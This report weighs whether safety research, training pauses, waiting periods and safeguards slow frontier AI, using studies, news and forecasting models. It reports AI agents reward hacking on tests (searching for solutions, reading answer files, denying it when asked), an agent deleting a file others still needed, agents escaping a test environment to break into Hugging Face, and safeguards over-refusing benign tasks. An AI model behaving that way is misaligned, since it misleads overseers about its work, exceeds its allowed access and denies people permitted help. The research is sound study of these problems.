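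Because the two reward models had also learned from different sets of solutions, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the kind of feedback differed. Process supervision still did better. An earlier study had found almost no difference between the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues think it used too little step-by-step feedback for the advantage to appear.

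"Let's Verify Step by Step" described its result as a negative alignment tax. The evidence for better mathematics is good, but the paper didn't measure the safety benefit. It argued that a model rewarded for steps that people approve of has less opportunity to exploit a flawed measure of success. The experiment improved the choice among 100 GPT-4 solutions to each problem, but didn't train GPT-4 to reason better.

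Later reasoning models kept the long chains of steps, but many of their developers went back to rewarding results. DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1 model mainly on rewards for correct final answers. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run code at almost no cost, while marking steps takes skilled people.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why this can work. It proves that, under standard assumptions about the training data, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, "up to polynomial factors" in the number of steps. If that factor were the square of the number of steps, a 100-step problem could still require 10,000 times as much data. But developers can generate and check solutions automatically, so they may prefer using far more data to paying people to mark steps. Once a cheaper method worked,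 any safety benefit of process supervision wasn't enough to make it the standard method.

### Reasoning about safety rules

More recent work trains models to check their own answers against written principles. In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) had a strong model turn three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) into 167 questions, such as whether an answer encourages illegal activity. They then took an "uncensored" 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which someone had retrained to stop refusing requests, and rewarded it for writing a draft, criticising it and improving it.

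Usefulness could not make up for harm in this system. An answer's basic reward was the lower of its harmlessness score and the average of its three scores. An answer that scored 1 for helpfulness, 1 for honesty and −0.5 for harmlessness would earn −0.5, although its average was 0.5.

The model answered 34% of one standard set of harmful requests harmfully, down from 91%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose by 4.09%, even though the training requests were all harmful and included no mathematics. It refused fewer than 1% of 200 harmless prompts.

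The gain in mathematics probably didn't come from reasoning about rules. Dineen and colleagues also tried ordinary preference training, which shows a model pairs of better and worse answers. With eight times as many training steps, this improved the model's mathematics by nearly the same amount. Removing the original model's refusals may have damaged its other abilities, and both kinds of safety training may have repaired some of the damage. In that case, the model only recovered an ability it had lost.

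QA-LIGN also takes a lot of computation for its size. By its formula, each of the 100 training updates requires 13,360 queries to a judging model (167 questions × 5 answers per request × 16 requests). Xie and colleagues found that training a model to copy reasoning about rules can still damage its abilities. QA-LIGN may have done less damage because it rewarded the model's own answers.

### Faking success

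Research on honesty is more likely to make models both safer and more useful. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, sometimes satisfy the test for success without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and examined every attempt. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. They passed the others by cheating, such as by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's files. A strict warning reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned.

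Cheating makes the alignment tax hard to measure. If a safety technique stopped all cheating and changed nothing else, the average score on these tasks would fall from 41.5% to 26.1%. This would look like a large loss of capability, even though the models could do as much as before.

Suppose a user has 100 tasks that take two hours each, and an AI agent can do 60 of them. If it reports the other 40 as failures and the user can trust it, the user spends 80 hours on those. If it fakes the other 40, the user also has to check all 100 results, which at half an hour each adds 50 hours and brings the total to 130. The honest agent saves 120 of the original 200 hours and the dishonest one saves 70, although both can do the same 60 tasks. A developer that uses agents for its own research would benefit in the same way, so more honest models could speed up the work on their successors.

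Asking an agent whether it cheated may not get an honest answer. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published a comparison of cheating rates across 20 models. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test covers 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from two news reports, Faisal's and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which is in Ukrainian:

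| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, so honesty and usefulness can go together. But the comparison doesn't show that either causes the other. Training against cheating may have made Astra better at its work, or Astra may have cheated less because it could do more of the tasks properly. OpenAI may also have spent more on both honesty and capability. The models differ in size, age, training data and much else, and the three Google models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

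The rates also depend on how well the testers detect cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both people and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting it, and plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. Researchers could better test whether training against cheating improves capability by training two copies of the same model, giving only one of them that training, and comparing how many tasks each solves without cheating.

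Developers have strong reasons of their own to reduce cheating by their models. InternetUA reports that in July OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. In August, an Anthropic study found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

### Did RLHF speed up AI?

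Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, thinks it has sped up AI only slightly. One critic disagreed in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano replied that people were mainly reacting to an easy-to-use chatbot, and hadn't noticed how much the underlying models had improved. Christiano also thought that training a model to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

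Christiano and his critic disagreed less about the size of the effect than about the principle. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that such an increase would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The Epoch index was then rising by about 6 points a year, so four weeks of progress is less than half a point. The critic thought the extra money was three to five times as effective as average AI spending. If the effect grows in proportion, Christiano's estimate for the investment rises from one or two weeks to between three and ten.

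These figures are guesses about ChatGPT, which owed only part of its success to RLHF. There is little evidence of how large that part was. OpenAI had released a model trained to imitate highly rated answers, then a successor trained with full RLHF. Christiano considered the successor a real but modest improvement, and the two models may have differed in other ways. The critic later cited Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot notorious for its hostile replies in February 2023, as an unsellable product made without RLHF, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

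Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have gained little time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly once they saw what it could do. Even on the critic's assumptions, RLHF seems to have sped up AI by weeks, not years, and mostly by attracting money and attention rather than by making models better at research.

### Safety tests that measure capability

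Some apparent safety gains may actually be capability gains. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave 26 chat models a capability score based on ordinary tests, then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the order is exactly the same, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score as less safe.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
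|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |

For comparison, scores on the math sections of two American college entrance exams have an 81.5% correlation. GPQA was designed partly for research on how people can supervise AI that knows more than they do. Huang and colleagues later used the same test to measure how much safety training reduces a model's capabilities.

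A high correlation between safety and capability scores doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable, because a larger model trained on more data does better on both kinds of test. A developer could build such a model and advertise its TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The negative correlation for sycophancy suggests that making models more capable won't fix every fault, although the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

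Ren and colleagues make a similar complaint about process supervision. They argue that "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI more capable than people, increasingly means step-by-step feedback and better mathematics. On this view, Lightman and colleagues were doing capability research. But the same method can serve both capability and safety, and measuring whether it reduces harm would show whether it does.

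How techniques are labeled also distorts estimates of the average alignment tax. Suppose researchers invent ten safety techniques. Three raise a model's score by 2 points each and seven lower it by 1 point each, so the average effect is a loss of 0.1 points. Developers adopt the three that raise the score, and people soon regard them as ordinary training. A later survey of "safety techniques" would then include only the other seven, for an average loss of 1 point, while a history of famous successes would include only the three, for an average gain of 2.

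RLHF is one example, since it began as alignment research and is now standard in commercial products. InstructGPT and process supervision are well known largely because they worked, so they provide little evidence of how often safety research makes models more capable. An unbiased estimate would have to count every project, including the failures, on a list of safety projects drawn up before anyone knew the results.

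### Was a requirement needed?

No law required the research behind these gains. OpenAI and Anthropic developed RLHF, and university researchers developed QA-LIGN. This supports Palmer and colleagues' objection that companies will make profitable innovations without a rule requiring them.

It is less clear whether safety-minded researchers saw the value of RLHF before others did. The critic in the LessWrong discussion claimed that, before ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other leading company to have built its own RLHF system. That overlooks DeepMind, which had described a chatbot trained with human feedback two months before ChatGPT's release. But if safety-minded researchers were first, they had found a profitable improvement that the rest of the industry had missed. Porter and van der Linde would expect such oversights, although here the researchers' own concern about safety, rather than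 a rule, drew attention to the opportunity.

Safety research has most clearly made models more capable when it trained them to follow instructions and reason correctly. There is much less evidence that training models to refuse harmful requests has done so. Customers want an assistant that follows instructions and reports its failures, but few will pay extra for one that refuses to help other people build weapons. Safety requirements are more likely to matter where customers won't pay for safety.

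A rule could also speed up the spread of techniques that are already worth using. If developers had to publish how often their agents cheat, the makers of the models that cheat most might lose customers until they fixed the problem. Fixing it would improve those models more than frontier models, because the best agents in Gray Swan's test already cheat in only about 1% of runs.

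## How much have pauses, testing and safeguards delayed frontier AI companies?

Frontier AI companies have held back several models for safety reasons, sometimes after an accident and sometimes as a precaution. Most of these delays lasted weeks, and the companies kept doing research in the meantime. Forecasters estimate that even Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model will postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

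| Date | What the company held back | Duration | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Anthropic: release of the first Claude | About six months | Research |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI: part of its frontier training | Two weeks | Other training and safety work |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | Work on the successor |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Other research |
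| November 2026 | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until safeguards improve | Internal use |
| From November 2026 | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Research with older models |

### What the companies did

Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but held it back for about six months. OpenAI gave the public a capable chatbot anyway and took the lead in a market that Anthropic might have opened. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Holding back the first Claude is a fair example of giving up a commercial lead, but it probably did little to slow the technology.

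OpenAI paused training in 2026 after an accident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Kahn reported in August that the company had paused training for two weeks and added security controls. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it also moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for caution. Early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules.

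In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but also more likely to get around an obstacle that someone put there on purpose. Constraining such behaviour may therefore reduce capability somewhat, unless developers can teach the model which obstacles to respect.

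GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a new Astra. It then had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. But without a rate for GPT-6.1, it is impossible to tell how much the extra time improved the model's behaviour.

In June, the Trump administration also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 by asking OpenAI to stagger it and approve access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. This resembles the queue that Sacks fears, although the government created it through a request rather than a new agency.

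Anthropic recently delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January as a precaution, because it had decided that they needed better alignment and better protection against theft. The main risk is theft of a model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, according to CEO Dario Amodei, no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

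Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. In the discussion below StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent its time and compute on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Both points are reasonable. Developers don't pretrain flagship models year-round, so a six-week pause sets a developer back less if it has other work for its computers during that time.

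Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause could slow later progress by reducing the company's income, but Anthropic has plenty of money for now. It raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November, and Kahn reported in August that it was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. If a new model would have added 20% to that revenue, each month without it would cost Anthropic about $1.1 billion, or little more than 1% of the money from the share sale.

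### Why a six-week delay may cost only days

Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A delay of 2 to 3 days equals about a tenth of a point on the Epoch index at the frontier's earlier pace of 14 points a year.

The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic hasn't stopped its research. Its researchers can keep improving algorithms and training data, and the delayed model can use whatever they discover. That model should therefore be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November, and later models may not be delayed at all.

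One lasting loss is that Anthropic's researchers have to wait six weeks longer for a better AI assistant. If the new model would make their research 6% faster, getting it 42 days late loses them about two and a half days of progress. If it would make them 50% faster, the same delay loses them 14 days. So a training delay of the same length sets research back further as AI does more of the work.

The loss would also be larger if Anthropic's next steps depended on the finished model. For example, researchers may need to see how a large model turned out before they can design the next one. If every later model also slipped by six weeks, the loss would be close to the full six weeks.

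### How a waiting period builds up

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period doesn't delay training, only the use of each new frontier model in capability research. Lifland estimates that such a wait would have a larger effect than the pretraining delay if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. Amodei's longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which he proposes for the whole industry, would do more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate the effect of a compute cap for the same group:

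| Constraint | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
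| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3½–5 months |
| Cap of 15% on compute for capability research from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI) | About a year |

A single wait delays research by less than its length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 50% faster than the last. During a 60-day wait, the researchers do work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so they lose 20 days. These losses add up, so after three such models the company is 60 days behind, provided that each takes longer than 60 days to develop.

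If every small improvement has to wait, the total delay is roughly L × ln(S), where L is the length of the wait, ln is the natural logarithm, and S is how many times faster research has become since the rule began. On this simplified calculation, the company is one waiting period behind once AI has made its research about 2.7 times faster, and two behind at about 7.4 times. Lifland similarly estimates a delay of about one waiting period at the first milestone and about two at the second.

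Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model separately and measured the delay to superintelligence, a still later milestone. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The longer wait has less effect per day, probably because it slows progress so much that the older model isn't as far behind the newer one. Gould and Bostock point out that four months is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

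These results depend heavily on how good AI becomes at choosing research projects. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that this ability improves quickly, and that compute grows by about 180% a year whatever else happens. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI improves much more slowly at one part of this work, judging whether success on a test reflects real value. This moved the expected date for AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything from June 2027 to February 2029. The 20-month delay is larger than the effect of any constraint in the table. If AI speeds up research less than the AI Futures Project expects, companies also lose less progress while waiting for a new model.

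Lifland's estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait is also generous because it applies the rule to every incremental improvement. A real rule would cover only models significantly more capable than those already in use, and developers would argue about which ones qualify. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests a stricter design. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and eventually 90.

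Under this design, the developer could continue training the model during the wait. annawang argues that delaying training as well would leave an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of better methods that the company hasn't yet used. Once training resumed, capability could jump. That jump is why a pretraining delay sets the company back only a little, but it could also make the delay less safe by leaving less time to notice new dangers.

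### Limiting compute instead

A waiting period before deployment has little effect at first, since the newest model is only slightly better than the one before, while a compute cap slows research as soon as it begins. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps but think the best policy would combine the two, because the waiting period has long-term benefits.

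Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with a company that uses about 66% of its compute to improve capabilities. Capping that share at 15% would leave less than a quarter as much compute for this work. If compute grows by 180% a year, the company had that much research compute about 17 months earlier. But it would keep its current algorithms, models and staff, so the delay should be shorter than 17 months. Larsen and Dean's rough estimate of about a year seems plausible on these figures.

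One proposal would have companies publish how they divide their compute and have an independent auditor check the figures. This would help show whether a pause is real. If Anthropic postponed pretraining but used the same computers for other capability research, its disclosure would show no fall in the compute used for capability work.

Larsen and Dean would give more compute to customers and safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) instead considers moving compute from customers to safety research. In Gan's economic model, this leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, whereas taking the compute from capability research delays them. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, using customers' compute for safety early on reduces the chance to 51%, and a 25% chance falls to 14%. Even the best rule Gan tested that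 also cut capability research came within one percentage point of these results.

So a company might become considerably safer without slowing its research. But the model assumes that the company already has a committed stock of compute, and it leaves out the possibility that disappointed customers pay less and the company then buys fewer computers. The percentages also depend on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured well. They are better evidence that the source of the compute matters than of how large the benefit would be.

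### What do safeguards cost to run?

Safeguards use compute every day, so they can delay a company more than a short pause does. OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra compute, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If OpenAI had to add 20% to all its research compute, each dollar would buy a sixth less research. With compute growing by 180% a year, this would put the company about nine weeks behind in usable compute. The delay in capability would be shorter, because progress also depends on people and ideas, but it could still exceed the few days that Anthropic is expected to lose from its pretraining delay.

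Monitoring may also make up for some of the time it takes. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If better monitoring prevents a two-week pause every year, it saves about 4% of the company's training time, which would offset only part of a 20% overhead. Parrack argues that a steadier pace might slow the United States little or not at all. OpenAI's setbacks make this plausible, but they don't show how many of them a slower pace would have prevented.

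Filters that block dangerous requests now need much less compute and refuse fewer ordinary requests. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with weapons such as biological ones, added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer users and raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, the company reported that a new version added about 1% to compute and refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The new version runs a low-compute check on every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a more powerful filter.

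Early car emissions controls similarly made cars worse, and better technology later removed much of the harm. As with other over-refusal, the average probably understates the effect on people such as biologists and security researchers. A developer can leave these filters out of its own research, but it has to monitor its research agents to stop them from escaping again, so the monitoring is more likely to slow capability progress.

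### Record progress in a cautious year

Capability has risen quickly despite the pauses, testing and safeguards. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, a record score of 174, up from a best of 162.5 in its September data. The frontier therefore gained 11.5 points in about ten weeks, compared with the roughly 3 points expected from the earlier trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record the same month, even though OpenAI had paused training in the summer and shelved a model in September.

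This is good evidence that stricter safety practices didn't stop rapid progress. It doesn't show that safety work helped, because nobody knows how well the models would have scored without it. Fable 5.2 might have reached 174 a few weeks earlier, or scored a point or two higher. Rapid progress may also have led companies to adopt stricter safety practices. OpenAI, for example, became more cautious partly because Astra seemed close to a dangerous level of skill at cyberattacks.

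Another cause is better documented. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought much of the increase came from AI's help with the work. ABC News covered the findings on 5 November in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). An acceleration of that size could easily hide the delay from a two-week pause.

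Anthropic's newest constraints also came too late to affect Fable 5.2, which the company released before Amodei announced the pretraining delay and the waiting period on 30 November. Any effect on capability will first appear in the next generation of models.

### Does one company's delay slow the others?

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With competitors this close, a delay at Anthropic alone can put it behind them but has a limited effect on the frontier. Suppose Anthropic would have released its next model on 1 March and OpenAI an equally good one on 15 March. If only Anthropic is six weeks late, the frontier is delayed by two weeks and OpenAI takes the lead. If both are six weeks late, the frontier is delayed by six weeks, unless a third company releases an equally good model sooner.

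Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that OpenAI has taken a similar step with its own next flagship model. Amodei would probably call this an example of a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. He writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

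Recruitment may well have that effect, but OpenAI had its own reasons to delay after its agents carried out a break-in and a model failed the company's safety standards. Mowshowitz adds that a company that stays ahead so that others will copy its safety practices also encourages them to race.

A law could bind every American company at once. Amodei's outline for one has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally.
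- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models and check how well companies protect them from theft.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A waiting period would limit how quickly new models could help to build their successors.
- The government could block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

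The first three parts would mostly take staff time and some compute. The waiting period, which an agency could lengthen substantially, would directly slow the cycle in which AI improves AI. The delay from the last part is impossible to estimate because it would depend on how quickly companies could satisfy the government. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over almost every decision, because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. The AI Futures Project prefers compute caps for now, because counting computers is easier for an auditor than judging whether a model is safe.

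OpenAI's leaders also want to limit progress unless companies can show that their safeguards are sufficient. However, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. A shared rule would let the companies keep competing while reducing the advantage of being the least careful, but it wouldn't bind companies in China.

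### Would China slow down too?

A slowdown in the United States would probably slow China somewhat, as the AI Futures Project argues, because Chinese developers learn from American models. One way they do this is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If Anthropic doesn't release a model, Chinese developers can't distil it through the public service, so withholding a release may slow them immediately. A delay in training should affect them only later, when the model would otherwise have been released.

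Even if American growth on the Epoch index were 10% slower and Chinese growth didn't change, a six-month American lead would last five years. If half of China's progress depended on American models and that half also slowed by 10%, Chinese growth would fall from 14 to 13.3 points a year and the lead would last ten years. Nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on American models, and the share may shrink as Chinese companies get better at their own research.

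Having more compute may matter more than a lead of a few months. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one. Because research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, Parrack thinks the American company is only about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. If the Chinese company used 66% of its compute for capabilities, the American company could match it with about 19% of its own. A 15% cap on the American company's share would leave it slightly slower than its rival, but a 20% cap would not.

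This comparison is less favourable for the United States if China combines several companies' computers in one project or obtains many more advanced chips despite American export controls. Parrack considers both possibilities and still thinks the United States has room to slow down if it protects its compute advantage.

Theft could also erase the American lead much faster than a short delay would. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of its Chinese competitors and the theft of its weights would wipe out that lead. If the pretraining delay sets the company back two and a half days, it protects the lead on average as long as the added security reduces the chance of such a theft by at least 1.4 percentage points. A slowdown lasting years is harder to justify this way. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably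 require an agreement with China.

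## What measurements would show the effect on frontier AI?

Nobody has measured how long safety constraints delay frontier AI at a leading company, so most estimates, including Lifland's, come from forecasting models. The companies already hold most of the data needed to measure the delay. Public capability scores are a poor substitute because a substantial slowdown could go unnoticed in them for years.

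### Why the public trend isn't enough

A rule that slowed growth by 10% would leave the frontier only 1.4 points lower on the Epoch index after one year. Successive record models in late 2026 differed by much more. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, 5 points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. If a company delayed a model like that from December to January, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety, the earlier year's gain would fall by 5 points.

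Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a standard error of about 2 points, so a gap would have to reach roughly 4 points to stand out from measurement error. A gap growing by 1.4 points a year would take almost three years to get that large. Averaging several models would shorten the wait somewhat, but only if researchers knew how fast the frontier would have advanced without the rule.

Researchers don't know how fast capabilities would have grown without a safety rule, and a wrong guess could reverse a study's result. Suppose growth on a capability index would have risen from 14 to 20 points a year because AI was doing more of the research, but a rule cut it by 10%, to 18. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the rule sped up growth by 4 points a year, when it actually slowed growth by 2. A useful study needs a better comparison, such as a second copy of the same model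 without the constraint.

### Matched training runs

A company could train two copies of a model identically, except that only one goes through safety training. This is affordable if the constraint applies to post-training, because both copies can start from the same pretrained model. To test a filter on the pretraining text, the company would have to pretrain twice.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun et al.) reports the alignment tax in benchmark points, but a loss of 2 points may be trivial on one test and serious on another. Researchers can make losses comparable by converting them into compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* converts improvements this way. If a technique raises the score of a model trained with compute C, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the technique's compute-equivalent gain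 is C′/C.

The same method works for losses. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a test score, and safety training takes away 0.5 points. To recover them, the developer needs about 12% more compute, because 10^(0.5/10) is about 1.12. This assumes that the loss stays at 0.5 points in the larger model.

The amount of compute needed to offset a loss in score depends on how much the score still improves with more compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds only 2 points, offsetting the same half-point loss takes 78% more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain as changing with scale, so a figure from a small model may not hold for a large one.

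The effect also differs greatly from test to test. Without InstructGPT's special training, matching its ability to follow instructions would have taken over 3,900 times as much compute, by the earlier survey's estimate. On many other language tests, the training brought no gain. A company could make its safety training look harmful or beneficial by choosing the test, so it should choose a broad set of tests in advance.

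Rathi and Radford (2026) ran small versions of this experiment in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with and without a filter that hid medical content, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering did not noticeably lower its scores on multiple-choice questions about other subjects, including biology. The filter's effect on medical performance grew with model size, so tests on the smallest models alone would have understated it.

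In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) confined most of what a 254-million-parameter model learned about biology to one part of the model, then deleted that part. This slowed the model's learning of general knowledge by 6%. If the slowdown were the same for a frontier model, a company whose compute grows by 180% a year would make up for it in about three weeks.

Both experiments measure the capability loss the researchers intended separately from the loss they wanted to avoid. A single average would count successful removal of dangerous knowledge as a failure to preserve capability.

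### What companies already publish

Anthropic comes closest to publishing such comparisons. It tests some "helpful-only" versions of its models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was far from being able to run an online influence campaign by itself, while the fully trained model refused to try. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also records the use of helpful-only versions in tests of biological risk.

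These results concern dangerous abilities. To measure the alignment tax, Anthropic would have to publish both versions' scores on ordinary tests of mathematics, coding and science. In some of its tests for dangerous abilities, OpenAI instead counts each refusal as a success. That gives a cautious upper limit on what the model could do, but it doesn't show how a version without safety training would score.

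Anthropic publishes a comparison for the safeguards it adds after training. It sells each of its top models in two forms, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When the safeguards in the previous version, Fable 5.1, detected a risky request, they could pass it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

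*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long computer tasks. The tasks covered subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, not cybersecurity, so the safeguards had apparently intervened by mistake. R&D World (2026) reports a similar gap for an earlier pair on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%.

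If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 5.1-point gap has a standard error of 2.8 points, so it is just small enough to be due to chance. The blog post treats the gap as certain because each score has a standard error of only about 2 points. Anthropic's explanation is better evidence that the gap is real, because it attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. Anthropic also says these safeguards were earlier and less precise, so the current loss may be smaller.

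This comparison measures what the public loses to the safeguards. It doesn't measure what Anthropic can do, since its researchers could leave the safeguards out of their own work. The two are easy to confuse when outsiders run the tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in the Agents' Last Exam test and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, so the evaluators had to report comparisons both with and without those tasks.

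A matched comparison also has to measure safety. Canale proposes measuring the capability loss at a fixed level of safety, so that a developer can't report a small loss for training that did little to improve safety. Safeguards may also fail to improve safety. For example, paddo quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 with its safeguards seemed slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker model answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

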